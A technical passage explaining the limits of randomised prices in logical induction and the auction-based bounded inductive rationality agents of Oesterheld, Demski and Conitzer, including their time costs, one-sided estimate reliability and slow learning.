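The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm still holds if the probability that each sentence is true depends linearly on the prices drawn, as with a sentence that is true with probability 1 − p. But if the dependence is quadratic, the problem is PPAD-hard even at a constant ε. In the previous section's construction with random numbers, the trader's average gain is the squared distance between p and F(p). The market can keep this gain small only if the prices it might draw include an approximate fixed point of F, so randomising does not avoid the fixed-point problem for such sentences.

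A partial remedy exists for a single event. Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster who randomises only between very close values, such as 29.99% and 30.01%, can remain calibrated in the smoothed sense even if others learn the forecast before they act. But with several outcomes, the known way to keep the random forecasts close together uses a fixed point.

Random prices also leave the reasoner without a single probability for each sentence, and using the average of the possible prices need not be safe. Suppose a trader buys only at prices between 20 and 80 cents, and buys the most, one share, at 50 cents. It buys nothing at 20 or 80 cents, so drawing one of these two prices at random is safe. But at their average of 50 cents, it buys a full share and can gain 50 cents.

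### Auctions instead of equilibrium prices

An agent that makes decisions may not need a price for every sentence. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes agents that repeatedly choose an option and estimate the reward, between 0 and 1, that they will get from it. They take advice from a collection of programs called hypotheses, each of which outputs a recommended option and a promised reward.

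The construction holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid, and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money and eventually cannot afford to win. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so it can bid again later. Finding the winner only requires comparing bids, so this procedure has no fixed-point step.

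If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to at most g(t) in round t, the agent needs time g(t)·q(t), where q can be any efficiently computable function that grows without limit, however slowly. This is nearly the best possible, because Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent can't run in time proportional to g(t), except in trivial cases. Similarly, a polynomial-time market cannot be a logical inductor, but here the agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses.

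The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If the reward promised by a hypothesis exceeds the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis, and the running total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit. These requirements imply that if an efficient program can always identify an option that yields a reward of at least L_t, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L_t. If distant digits of π are unpredictable to programs with the agent's running time, the agent also learns to bet on them as if they were random.

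Self-reference causes much less trouble for such an agent. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, it can work out that the other would have paid more. But a hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a payoff of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent learns to take that option almost every time, without ever having to value the one it rejects.

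The drawback of this simplicity is that the estimates are reliable in only one direction. Suppose the agent has a single option, which pays 1 if its estimate is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If a hypothesis that promises 0.6 wins, the estimate is too high, so the option pays nothing and the hypothesis loses money. A hypothesis that promises 0.49 receives 1 when it wins, but one that promises 0.499 outbids it and also receives 1. The estimate therefore rises towards 0.5 from below while the agent receives 1 almost every time. The theory allows the estimate to remain about 0.5 too low forever, whereas in a logical inductor's market a trader could exploit such an error by buying.

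Learning can also be very slow. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. Over a million rounds, the allowances total only about 24, so the agent's average overestimate is at most 0.000024. But if hypothesis 1,000 never wins with a smaller bid, it needs about e^500,000 rounds to save up a bid of 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets the requirements and shortens the wait to about 60 billion rounds.

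Unlike logical induction, the theory does not guarantee consistent beliefs about related sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could. They conjecture that a logical inductor combined with random or pseudorandom choices could be used to build one of their agents, but this would bring back the fixed-point problem that the auction avoids.
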